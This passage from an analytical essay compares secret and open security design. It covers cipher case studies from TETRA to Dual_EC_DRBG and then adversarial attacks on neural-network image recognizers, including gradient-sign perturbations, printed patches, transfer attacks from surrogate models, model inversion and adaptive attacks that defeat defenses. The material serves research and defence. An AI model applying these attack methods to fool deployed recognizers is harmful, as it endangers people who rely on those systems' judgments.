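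The researchers found four other flaws, and the worst affects every TETRA cipher. A TETRA radio encrypts a message m by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits k to give c = m ⊕ k, where ⊕ gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different bits. The stream depends on the key and the network's time, so it should not repeat before the network changes its keys. But radios take the time from an unprotected broadcast. An attacker can pose as a base station, set a radio's clock back to the time of an earlier message, and make the radio encrypt a second message m′ with the same stream. Combining the two encrypted messages cancels the stream, giving c ⊕ c′ = m ⊕ m′, so an attacker who correctly guesses part of one message learns the same part of the other.

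Anyone could have found this flaw in the published parts of the standard, but Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secrecy around the ciphers discouraged researchers from studying TETRA at all.

Midnight Blue began work in January 2021 and first contacted the Dutch cybersecurity authorities that December, so a small team needed about a year to get past the secrecy and find problems worth reporting, while the public had to wait 28 years to learn of them. In Anderson's model, secrecy slows testers and attackers by the same factor λ, but here it probably slowed honest researchers more. Meijer and colleagues point out that an academic who signs a nondisclosure agreement cannot publish, while a hostile state can steal the specification.

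ETSI (2023) rejected the word "backdoor" and said that export controls had determined the strength of the encryption. Midnight Blue also thinks export rules were the likely reason. If so, the weakness was deliberate, and secrecy kept many customers from learning of it. Even if they had known, some could not have switched to a stronger cipher. In Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, ETSI's representative acknowledged that only public safety authorities may use TEA2 in Europe, which excludes railways and pipelines.

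TEA2 and TEA3 did much better. Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness in the core of either. However, one table in TEA3 has a duplicate entry that looks like a mistake, and they advised against using TEA3 until someone had studied it further. ETSI cited this result as the outcome of "extensive analysis", although the researchers called their work an initial assessment.

That November, ETSI (2023) announced that it would publish all of the ciphers, including three new ones from 2022, and welcomed academic review. It explained that secret algorithms had been common practice in the early 1990s, but that public review lets people find and fix flaws before a cipher is in wide use. This came late for TETRA, whose radios were already in use. Repairing TEA1 would make it incompatible with existing radios, and a network that changes ciphers has to update or replace every radio at once.

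In 2023, both ETSI and Midnight Blue recommended that TEA1 users add end-to-end encryption, a second layer that only the sender and receiver can remove. These products were also secret, and Meijer and colleagues warned that they could not vouch for them. Two years later, the same team extracted one from a radio made by Sepura. The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025) reports that one of the product's settings cuts a 128-bit key to 56 bits, and that an attacker without any key can insert false speech into a call. Radios on networks that support several ciphers use the same network key for all of them, so an attacker who cracks TEA1 can also read TEA2 and TEA3 traffic. ETSI's repair for the clock attack did not work.

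ETSI replied that the end-to-end encryption was not part of the standard and that an industry group had produced it. It is unclear who uses the weakened setting or whether they know about it, according to a passage quoted in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* (Schneier, 2025).

### HALFLOOP-24, a published cipher that nobody checked

Academics also broke the American military radio cipher HALFLOOP-24, but its design was never secret. The Defense Department published it in a standard in 2017. Long-range shortwave radios use the cipher to protect the short signals that set up a connection, but not the conversation that follows. Without that protection, an enemy could send forged signals to disconnect radios, or work out who is calling whom.

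HALFLOOP-24 borrows most of its parts from the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the main American civilian cipher, but works on blocks of only 24 bits to fit the radio signals. It also mixes into the key a "tweak", a public value made from the date, time and frequency, so that the same signal looks different each time. *Breaking HALFLOOP-24* (Dansarie, Derbez and colleagues, 2022), the first published outside analysis, showed that this mixing was badly designed. If two signals differ in a certain way and their tweaks differ in the same way, the differences cancel, and the cipher processes both signals identically for the first five of its ten rounds, so an attacker has to deal with only the other five.

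At first the attack seemed to pose little practical threat, because it also needed a rare coincidence in the encrypted signals. An eavesdropper would have had to record about 541 years of busy traffic for an even chance of success. Within about a year, *Cryptanalysis of HALFLOOP Block Ciphers*, by Leander, Rasoolzadeh and Stennes, showed how to attack the cipher without the coincidence, which cut the traffic needed to two hours.

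HALFLOOP's designers could have found a warning in the open literature. In 2009 Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich published attacks on two versions of AES that exploited the way it derives its round keys, and Dansarie and colleagues say HALFLOOP-24 has the same problem. HALFLOOP's predecessor, SoDark, dates from 1992 and has a 56-bit key. It went even longer without a known security analysis, until *Cryptanalysis of the SoDark Cipher for HF Radio Automatic Link Establishment* (Dansarie, 2021) presented the first one and an attack that recovers the key in about an hour.

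Publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone will examine it. Hall and colleagues repeat a warning by the security expert Bruce Schneier that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly. HALFLOOP seems to have met neither condition. According to heise's *38C3*, Lukas Stennes, who worked on both attacks, said NATO had received the results before publication and had not responded.

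### Skipjack, a secret cipher that held

Skipjack is the best public evidence that experts can design a good cipher in secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, developed it in the 1980s with an 80-bit key. In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed using it in the Clipper chip, a sealed component for encrypting telephone calls. Each chip would also send an encrypted copy of the call's key, which officials with legal authority could decrypt to listen in. Skipjack was classified, and many cryptographers refused to trust it.

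The government responded by giving five outside experts classified access. They were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of the company BBN, David Maher of AT&T, and Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on an earlier national cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). They studied the design and the NSA's evaluations, ran some tests of their own, and reported within weeks, in July 1993.

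The five reviewers found no significant risk that anyone could break Skipjack by a shortcut. They also estimated that searching all of its keys would not become as cheap as searching all DES keys was in 1993 for another 36 years. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than the DES key, and each extra bit adds a year and a half if the cost of computing halves every 18 months.

The reviewers added that Skipjack's strength did not depend on its secrecy. The government had other reasons to classify it, such as stopping people from building compatible devices that left out the locked copy of the key. Critics were not satisfied, because the government had chosen the reviewers, who had little time and relied heavily on the NSA's work.

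The first serious flaw appeared in the parts of the Clipper system that the reviewers had left for a later report. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype encryption card that used the same scheme, with only black-box access to it. The receiving card would decrypt a call only if the locked copy of the key passed a 16-bit checksum. A random forgery had a 1 in 2^16 (65,536) chance of passing. Blaze calculated that finding a working forgery with the card would take about 42 minutes on average. A user could then have Skipjack's full protection while officials got a useless copy of the key.

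The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998, when the Defense Department wanted to run it in ordinary software. Within about a day, Eli Biham, Adi Shamir and colleagues had found an attack on a version cut from 32 rounds to 16. Within months they could attack 31 rounds by using differences between messages that the cipher can never produce. That attack was only slightly faster than trying every key, and it did not work on the full cipher. In 2002 another researcher published an attack on all 32 rounds, but in 2009 the same researcher co-wrote a paper acknowledging that no such attack was known.

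The five reviewers were therefore right about the cipher, as far as anyone has shown in public, but one spare round is a thin margin. By comparison, AES with a 128-bit key has 10 rounds, and the best attacks that are much faster than trying every key reach 7 of them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA calculated Skipjack's margin exactly or did not know of the 31-round technique and was lucky.

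### What the NSA knew about DES

The NSA has sometimes been far ahead of the public. IBM designed DES in the 1970s with advice from the NSA, and the government published the full algorithm in 1975 but not the reasons behind it. Outsiders were especially suspicious of DES's S-boxes, small tables that replace one group of bits with another. Many thought the NSA might have hidden a weakness in them.

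In 1990 Biham and Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference and tracks how that difference moves through the cipher. It broke several ciphers, including FEAL, which the Japanese telephone company NTT had designed in the 1980s. DES resisted it surprisingly well. The best version of the attack needed the encryptions of about 2^47 (roughly 140 trillion) chosen messages. Small changes to the S-boxes made DES much weaker against the attack.

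Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained why in 1994. IBM had known about the technique by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the company kept quiet because publication would have revealed a powerful method of attack and reduced the American lead in cryptography. This secret expertise made DES stronger, but keeping it secret meant that for about 16 years civilian designers built ciphers such as FEAL without knowing about the attack.

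But the NSA also encouraged a short key. A Senate committee reported in 1978 that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two Stanford cryptographers, had objected publicly, and estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. Although outsiders were wrong about the S-boxes, they were right that the key was too short, which they could check with simple arithmetic.

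The NSA's lead appears to have shrunk since then. In 1995 the agency made a small change to SHA, a public standard for computing short fingerprints of files, to correct a flaw it would not describe. Three years later, two French researchers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, published an attack on the original version.

### Open contests

To replace DES, the American standards agency NIST held a public contest. In 1998 it accepted 15 candidates from teams around the world and invited everyone to attack them. Cryptographers found weaknesses in Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, almost as soon as its designers presented it, and several others failed in the first year. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and it became AES. The government approved AES for classified information in 2003, and the American military now uses it to protect secrets.

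NIST used the same approach for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist future quantum computers, and accepted 69 candidates in 2017. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein found in 2023 that researchers had broken nearly half of them, at least in their weakest versions. These were serious designs, mostly by specialists, so even a capable team's new, untested cipher has a high chance of failing.

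Two of the failures came very late. Rainbow, a digital signature method from 2005, was one of three finalists in its category. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, then at IBM Research, showed how to recover a key for Rainbow's smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. NIST announced its choices less than five months later.

SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, was based on an idea from 2011. In July 2022, NIST did not select it but kept it under consideration. By the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium had broken it using a theorem from 1997. Their program took about an hour on a single processor core.

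The contest worked, because researchers found both flaws before NIST adopted either design. But SIKE had survived 11 years of public study and Rainbow 17, and a shorter contest might have approved them. Only a small group of specialists knew the mathematics behind SIKE, and the theorem used to break it came from a neighboring field, whose researchers had not been examining SIKE even though its design was public.

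### Dual_EC_DRBG, a secret inside an open standard

Programs make keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard for generating random numbers that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator the NSA had promoted. Its public design used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve (a set of points with a rule for adding them together), but the standard did not convincingly explain where Q came from.

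The generator starts from a secret number s. It multiplies Q by s, outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of the result, and uses the coordinate of sP as its next secret number. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. From the output, this person can guess the few missing bits and recover the point sQ. Multiplying by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

which reveals the next secret number and everything the generator will produce afterwards. Nobody else can calculate d from P and Q in any reasonable time.

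Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in August 2007, 14 months after the standard was published. They could not prove that anyone knew d, and the standard stayed in force. The security company RSA had made Dual_EC the default in a widely used software toolkit, and Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract to do so. NIST advised against the generator only in September 2013, after newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor.

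Others had meanwhile taken advantage of the design. A weakness planted for one party's use may also give an enemy a place to plant its own. Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual_EC in some of its firewalls with a different Q. In 2012 unknown intruders replaced that Q with another, which probably let them read encrypted traffic. Juniper discovered the change in 2015.

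Open review failed here mainly because nobody acted on it. Two researchers found the danger quickly, but the responsible agency withdrew its support only after six years and a leak of classified documents. Secrecy also contributed, because the only fact that could have settled the argument was whether someone at the NSA knew d.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

The latest case is a clearer failure of open review. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

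The statement does not name any algorithms, but the companies recommend the post-quantum standards as the remedy. The affected methods are therefore probably among those the standards replace, which computers use to agree on keys and sign messages. Most of the commonly used methods of this kind have been public for decades, and many of the world's best mathematicians have studied them. If one of these methods is affected, academic cryptographers missed its flaws despite having complete access to the design.

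This case does not show that secrecy would have done better. An enemy with a similar model could have searched for the same weaknesses whether or not the companies had looked, and a secret algorithm in every browser and phone would not have stayed secret. The case also resembles TETRA, where a second group had independently found the TEA1 flaw. But the companies do not say whether they found the same weaknesses, so the case gives no reliable rediscovery rate.

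The companies chose something close to Swire's information-sharing approach. They told the government promptly and agreed with it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and exact discovery dates. They also plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years early. Other owners of vulnerable software can make the same move without knowing the flaw, because NIST's open contest had already produced a replacement.

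Withholding the details also has drawbacks. On December 2, three federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Most outsiders could not judge which description was more accurate. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

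The companies are also strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop attacks on widely used cryptography. This will slow criminals, but it may also keep academic cryptographers from using the most capable tools to search for flaws. The companies themselves argue for testing because "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", yet fewer people will be able to make those attempts with the best models.

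### Breaks that nobody publishes

All of these cases are known only because somebody made them public. An intelligence agency that breaks another country's cipher keeps quiet so that it can go on reading the messages. Polish mathematicians first broke the German army's Enigma machine in 1932, and Germany used versions of it until 1945. The British government kept its wartime success against Enigma secret until the 1970s.

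The owners of a secret cipher have reasons to stay silent too. If the NSA finds a flaw in one of its classified ciphers, it can replace the cipher without telling anyone. Outsiders don't learn how often this happens or how many classified ciphers have survived decades of serious attack. Skipjack is a rare exception, but it may not be typical of classified ciphers, since the NSA intended it for civilian telephones and might have refused to declassify a weaker design.

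Academics do not always publish the flaws they find. After Midnight Blue extracted the TETRA ciphers, it learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had received TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source, had found the same weakness in TEA1, and did not intend to publish it. At least two groups outside ETSI's circle therefore knew that TEA1 gave almost no protection before its users did. Midnight Blue has no hard evidence that anyone exploited the flaw, but says such an attack is impossible to detect.

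The public record may make secret ciphers look either weaker or stronger than they are. Publicly known failures come largely from mass-market equipment, such as mobile phones and police radios, because researchers can buy it. The best military ciphers may be much stronger than the ones in this equipment. But some secret ciphers may have failed without their users finding out. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to governments for decades while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it and arranged for some of the designs to be weak. The full story became public only in 2020.

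The record of failures is more complete for open ciphers, because anyone can count the candidates in a public contest and see how many failed. Nobody outside the agencies can do the same for classified ciphers, so the record cannot show which kind fails more often.

### What the record supports

It is still possible to compare how long outsiders took in the cases that did become public.

| Design | What outsiders had | First serious published finding | Delay |
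|---|---|---|---|
| TEA1 | Radios on the market, with the cipher hidden inside | Key search in under a minute, 2023 | 28 years |
| HALFLOOP-24 | Full design from 2017 | Flawed tweak, 2022 | 5 years |
| Clipper's locked key copy | A prototype card | Forgery in under an hour, 1994 | About a year after the announcement |
| Skipjack | Full design from 1998 | 31 of 32 rounds, with no break of the full cipher | Months |
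| Rainbow | Full design from 2005 | Key recovery in a weekend, 2022 | 17 years |
| SIKE | Basic method from 2011 | Key recovery in an hour, 2022 | 11 years |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Full design from 2006, without the origin of Q | Possible backdoor, 2007 | 14 months |

How soon an attack is found depends at least as much on the skilled attention a design gets as on whether it is public. Skipjack and Clipper attracted attacks quickly because they were at the center of a political fight, and many skilled people wanted to prove the government wrong. HALFLOOP-24 lasted five years because hardly anyone looked. Rainbow, by contrast, lasted 17 years because the attack was hard to find.

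Secrecy did the most damage where the designer and the user wanted different things. TEA1's users wanted strong encryption, but its designers had to satisfy export rules. Skipjack's designers wanted the cipher itself to be strong, and secrecy does not seem to have weakened it. A military that buys a secret design should therefore ask whether the builder or a regulator gains from a weakness the buyer cannot see.

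The Skipjack review is the closest cryptography has come to testing a classified design with cleared outsiders. Five people reached the right conclusion about the cipher in a few weeks, helped by years of NSA analysis. One case is weak evidence, and the Clipper flaw was outside the part they had finished reviewing. They might well have caught it if they had examined the checksum in 1993, since finding it took no special knowledge of Skipjack.

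Early testing was far more useful than late testing. NIST lost little when Rainbow and SIKE failed, but TETRA's owners face replacing or updating radios in more than 100 countries. For a classified cipher, the record supports giving skilled outsiders access to the whole system before anyone fields it, and requiring the owner to act on what they find. This advice may not suit neural networks as well, because their owners may be unable to repair a flaw or switch to a design without it.

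## Do the lessons from ciphers apply to neural networks?

Neural networks differ from ciphers in two ways that make secrecy more valuable. A network has no short key that users can change after a leak. Also, while publishing a good cipher helps an attacker little, an attacker who has a network's weights can use them to work out how to alter an image so that the network misreads it.

Outside scrutiny also has a strong record of finding flaws in neural networks. Many defenses seemed to work until someone other than their inventors attacked them. But the case for opening a military design to outsiders depends on whether the army can repair the flaws they find, and repairs to neural networks often work only in part.

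### A lock without a key

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, applied Kerckhoffs's principle to neural networks. In their version, the defender may keep a small amount of information secret, but only if the defender can efficiently replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system.

The drone's weights fail the first condition because retraining is slow. Whether they meet the second depends on who can query the recognizer. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) describes how attackers send a model chosen inputs, record its answers and use them to train a copy, called a surrogate model. Papernot concluded that keeping a design secret adds little security, because attackers may copy the model this way or extract it from a device, and an insider may leak it. Copying by query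 is a serious problem for a company that sells access to its model, but an enemy on the ground cannot submit images to a drone and read the scores. The drone's weights are more at risk from an enemy who recovers them from a wreck or an insider who leaks them.

A network can use something somewhat like a key. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a legitimate secret, so the drone could shift and resize each camera frame by a random amount before passing it to the recognizer. The enemy may know the range of possible changes but not which one comes next. This protects much less than a cipher's key does, because decrypting a message with one wrong bit in the key produces nonsense, while a painted pattern that fools the recognizer after most of these changes will probably fool it after the next one too.

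### How the weights point to an attack

Training a network and attacking it rely on the same calculation. During training, a program measures how wrong the network's answer is and works out how a small change to each weight would affect the error. It then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. An attacker leaves the weights alone, works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the error, and moves the pixels in the direction that increases it. The simplest version of the attack is

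x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y)).

Here x is the original image, f is the recognizer and y is the correct label, such as "truck". The loss, L, is low when the recognizer gives the correct label with high confidence, and high otherwise. The gradient, ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number in the image increases. The sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative. Every number in the image therefore moves by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss.

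Tiny changes add up because an image contains so many numbers. A 224 by 224 pixel color image has 150,528, each usually between 0 and 255. Suppose changing a typical number by 1 changes the loss by 0.00001. Changing one number by 4 then has no noticeable effect, but changing all of them by 4 in the right directions raises the loss by about 6. With the usual logarithmic loss, this cuts the recognizer's confidence in "truck" from 99% to about 0.2%. Real networks are less regular, so attackers normally adjust the whole image in many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

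Cipher designers make sure that changing one bit of the key or the message changes about half of the output bits unpredictably, so an attacker whose guess is nearly right gets no hint of it. Nobody can build an ordinary neural network this way, because training depends on gradients.

An enemy cannot change individual pixels inside the drone's camera, but they can print or paint a patch. To design one, an attacker pastes a trial patch onto many images at different angles and sizes, and uses gradients to improve its average effect. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, made 94 kinds of patches, mostly to hide people from detectors. They printed and photographed 30 of them, and these worked less well at nine meters than up close. Reconnaissance drones fly much higher than that, so an enemy would need a large patch.

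Attackers without the weights have to estimate the gradient from the model's scores. The direct method changes one number at a time, so a single step takes 150,529 queries for the image above. Someone with the weights gets the same information from one calculation. Better estimation methods need fewer queries, but still a great many.

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) argues against openness. The team, from Microsoft and the University of Washington, had examined deployed machine learning systems that had millions of users, with full access to the systems' internals. They concluded that releasing a model's architecture and weights "enables strictly stronger attacks", since an attacker who has the weights can still use every method that works without them. They also noticed that designers of such systems preferred to rely on hiding the design.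 But attackers with complete knowledge still seldom succeeded on their first attempt, so a system that stops responding after several suspicious inputs keeps some protection even after a leak.

Weights can also reveal the training data. *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2023) describes model inversion, in which an attacker produces pictures with an image generator and adjusts them to maximize the target model's confidence in a chosen label. The results can reveal sensitive features of the training images. An enemy with the drone's weights might learn which variant of a tank the army had photographed.

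### Attacks prepared on other models

Keeping the weights secret would be pointless if transfer attacks worked perfectly, and they do work surprisingly well against some commercial systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images using public models that match pictures with text. They then submitted the images to commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI without knowing those models' weights or architecture. In hundreds of attempts to make six such models misidentify people or overlook explicit content, they succeeded 22% to 100% of the time. They deliberately used a basic method that researchers had known for years, so a determined attacker could do better.

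A military recognizer may be harder to attack in this way. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026), which reviews earlier research, reports that transfer can weaken substantially when the surrogate and the target differ in architecture or in the source and balance of their training data. If a contractor trained the recognizer from scratch on classified infrared images taken from above, an attacker would have no closely related public model to use as a surrogate. If the contractor started with a public model and trained it further, the attacker could use that public model.

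In Anderson's model, the difficulty factor λ could be very large for the recognizer trained from scratch and close to 1 for the adapted one. Even a large λ would not protect against everything. The same review notes that simple changes to an image, designed without reference to any model, can also be effective, and mud and netting can be applied without computing gradients.

### What a defender loses by admitting to a defense

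In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested what happens when an attacker learns that a model has a defense against adversarial examples but not how the defense works. They ran nine transfer attacks with 181 models, some defended and some not, using 18 as surrogates and the other 163 as targets.

Attackers did better when the surrogate matched the target. An attack on a defended model, for example, worked best if the attacker had prepared it on another defended model. The table shows the percentage of images that the target misclassified under an attack called VNI-FGSM. The images came from ImageNet, a large public set of everyday photographs.

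| | Defender uses an ordinary model | Defender uses a defended model |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker prepares on an ordinary model** | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| **Attacker prepares on a defended model** | 34.84 | 36.41 |

Even with no attack, ordinary models misclassified 24.22% of the images and defended models 28.34%.

Fenaux and colleagues treated the table as a game in which the attacker wants a high number and the defender a low one. In the simultaneous version, neither side knows what the other has chosen. A defender who always used a defended model would face an attacker who always prepared on one, and the result would be 36.41%. The defender can do slightly better by sometimes using an ordinary model at random. The best probability q is the one that leaves the attacker with nothing to gain from either choice:

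58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q).

This gives q = 0.2153, so the defender uses an ordinary model about 22% of the time, and 36.07% of images are misclassified whatever the attacker does.

In the sequential version, the defender chooses one kind of model and reveals the choice before the attacker moves. An ordinary model would lead to 58.16% and a defended one to 36.41%, so the defender picks the defended model. Revealing the choice leaves the defender 36.41 − 36.07 = 0.34 percentage points worse off.

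Fenaux and colleagues repeated the comparison for all nine attacks on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Disclosure left the defender between 0.02 and 1.04 points worse off in 11 of the 18 cases and no worse off in the other seven. If the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, disclosure left the defender 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet and no worse off on CIFAR-10.

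The defense's benefit was far larger than the loss from revealing that it existed. In the table, the defense lowered the attacker's best result from 58.16% to 36.41%. That 21.75-point drop is about 64 times what the defender lost by revealing it had a defense. In the case where disclosure did the most harm, the defender lost 1.04 points from it but gained about 71 from the defense. An army that could get a good defense only by letting the enemy know it had one should clearly accept.

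In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the defender can announce the odds of using each kind of model without losing anything, as long as each draw stays secret. The odds are then like a published cipher, and the draw is like its key. Few commanders would leave the recognizer undefended on one drone in five to gain a third of a point, but Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a random mixture of different defenses might achieve more.

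Secrecy is more useful against a careless enemy. Earlier studies of transfer attacks almost always used ordinary surrogates. An attacker who used one against a defended model would fall short of the best result by 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on ImageNet. A foreign military laboratory is unlikely to make this mistake for long.

These results come from small digital changes to public images, in which no pixel value changed by more than 8 out of 255, or 4 for ImageNet. They may not hold for physical changes, such as paint on a truck. They also cover only the effect of disclosing a single yes-or-no fact, and leaking the weights would be much worse.

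*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which collected test results for 186 defended models, allows a rough estimate of that loss. White-box attacks of the same size left defended models with an average accuracy of 53.44% on CIFAR-10 and 46.69% on ImageNet, or error rates of about 47% and 53%. The best transfer attacks in the study by Fenaux and colleagues produced error rates of about 29% and 36%. Keeping the weights secret therefore lowered the error rate by about 17 points on both sets, although the two studies did not cover exactly the same models. For an army, this suggests guarding the weights closely and worrying much less about whether the enemy knows a defense exists.

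### Defenses that failed once others attacked them

Inventors of defenses have often misjudged their own work. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers had quickly shown that most proposed defenses were tested incorrectly or incompletely.

The best-known example is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2018. They examined nine defenses that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year, and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, which is a kind of security by obscurity inside the model. A defense might round off pixel values, so that a very small change appears to have no effect. Standard attacks then fail because they rely on the gradient for direction. But the images that fool the model still exist, and an attacker can find them by approximating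 the missing gradient or using a surrogate. The researchers broke six of the seven defenses completely and the other partly.

Their method was the adaptive attack, which an attacker designs for one particular defense with full knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use, because existing attacks were designed for older defenses and may fail against a new one for superficial reasons. Random testing is even weaker, because a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion cases, while an attacker searches for such failures deliberately. A government test office that flies the drone over a thousand ordinary trucks will learn how often the recognizer fails by accident, but very little about how easily an enemy can make it fail.

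The problem persisted when Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defenses against patches. Before any adaptive attack, the best raised a standard detection score for people from about 31 to about 77 out of 100. Adaptive attacks then substantially bypassed many of the defenses, including some that had scored well. A few held up better, mainly those that used large, complex models or randomness, or that looked for features a patch cannot lose without becoming less effective. One of the most robust took about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a drone.

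Even inventors who try to attack their own defenses can miss weaknesses. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes a defense for training data. Its inventors had tried several changes to the standard attack but had not tried two of them together, and that combination exposed a weakness. *Keep It Real* (2025) notes that defenses often look more robust than they are when nobody has tested them with strong attacks designed to defeat them.

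These failures are good evidence for letting skilled outsiders test a defense with full access, but weaker evidence for publishing it. Carlini and colleagues cite 17 papers that exposed faulty defenses, and Carlini was an author of seven, so a small number of people did much of this work. An army could in principle show its recognizer to a few such people without publishing it. But it would have to choose them well, whereas if it published the recognizer, it would not need to know in advance who would find the flaw.

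### The argument for openness

Hall and colleagues argue that AI developers should learn from the security profession's long experience with open designs. They value published attacks because other designers learn what to avoid and researchers find out which assumptions are unsafe, benefits that go beyond repairing a single system. The 2018 study is a good example, since researchers across the field learned from it how to test defenses. Staff of a classified program can read that literature and benefit from it at no risk, but only the testers the program admits can check whether its own defense repeats an old mistake.

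Hall and colleagues also want designers to state what a system does not guarantee, in enough detail that anyone who thinks of a threat can check whether the system is meant to withstand it. Security engineers do this with threat models, which state which kinds of attackers a design should resist and under what conditions. A developer might write that the drone's recognizer should resist changes in light and partial cover, but not patterns designed by an enemy with access to its weights. Hall and colleagues found that AI researchers had focused more on what their models guarantee than on what they do not.

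Hall and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with ordinary security does not always hold. Publishing an untrained network gives testers too little information, because its behavior depends on the training data, but publishing the data may expose private or secret material. Disclosing the measure that a system optimizes can also make the system easier to game. They know of no good parallel in security, where understanding a sound design does not make it less useful. They also mention a suggestion that AI resembles biosecurity more than computer security, because its vulnerabilities are similarly hard to fix. For weapons, the difficulty of fixing flaws is the most serious difference, since the case for outside scrutiny in Anderson's model rests on the assumption that someone fixes each flaw as soon as a tester finds it.

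### Can anyone repair what testers find?

Programmers can usually fix an error in ordinary code by correcting the faulty lines. An error in a neural network can't be traced to a faulty line, because the same weights that make it misclassify one patterned truck also help it recognize thousands of other vehicles. The usual repair is to train the network further on the inputs it misclassified.

Adversarial training does this systematically. At each step, a program attacks the current version of the network, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. It is the most widely studied defense, and it helps. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's collection classified 75.28% of images correctly under attack. After years of public competition on one of the field's simplest image sets, an attacker could still fool that model on about a quarter of the images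 with changes that people would hardly notice.

The improvement also comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. The same model correctly classified 93.6% of them, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Across the four groups of models that Bunzel examined, defended models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on these images than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. An army that retrained its recognizer this way might miss more trucks in normal use in order to miss fewer when the enemy used a pattern.

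Repairing one weakness can also reopen another. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) simulated a defender who learns of new attacks one at a time. They first trained a model to resist small changes to pixel values. It classified 69.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under that attack, but only 2.08% when an attacker slightly warped the images instead. Retraining on warped images raised accuracy on them to 54.5% but lowered accuracy under the original attack to 45.45%. When they retrained the model on a third attack, its accuracy on warped images fell to 11.17%, erasing more than four-fifths of the earlier gain.

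Better retraining methods reduce this loss. Dai and colleagues added a penalty for large changes in the model's internal scores under attack, which cut the drop on warped images from about 43 points to 14. Retraining on all the known attacks together nearly eliminated the drop, but took more than three times as long.

The defender then faces another limit, because a real enemy can choose whichever attack works best on each image. When Dai and colleagues retrained on all known attacks, accuracy against such an enemy was 69.7% with one known attack, 51.32% with two, 35.18% with three and 36.02% with four. They also tested models trained on only one attack against a collection of 12. Without the penalty or a similar addition, these models withstood all 12 on about 1% of images or fewer, and the best variant did so on 8.36%.

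Zheng and colleagues had more encouraging results with patches. They retrained three defenses on their large collection and improved detection by about 15 points on average. Some of the benefit carried over to patches outside the collection. One defense went from a score of 4.17 to 71.29 against an unfamiliar type of patch, although another improved only from 18.29 to 22.36 against the same type. A varied collection of attacks, which is what outside testers would supply, can therefore improve a defense against attacks it was not trained on. But the attackers in this test designed their patches against the detectors alone and had no chance to adapt to the retrained defenses.

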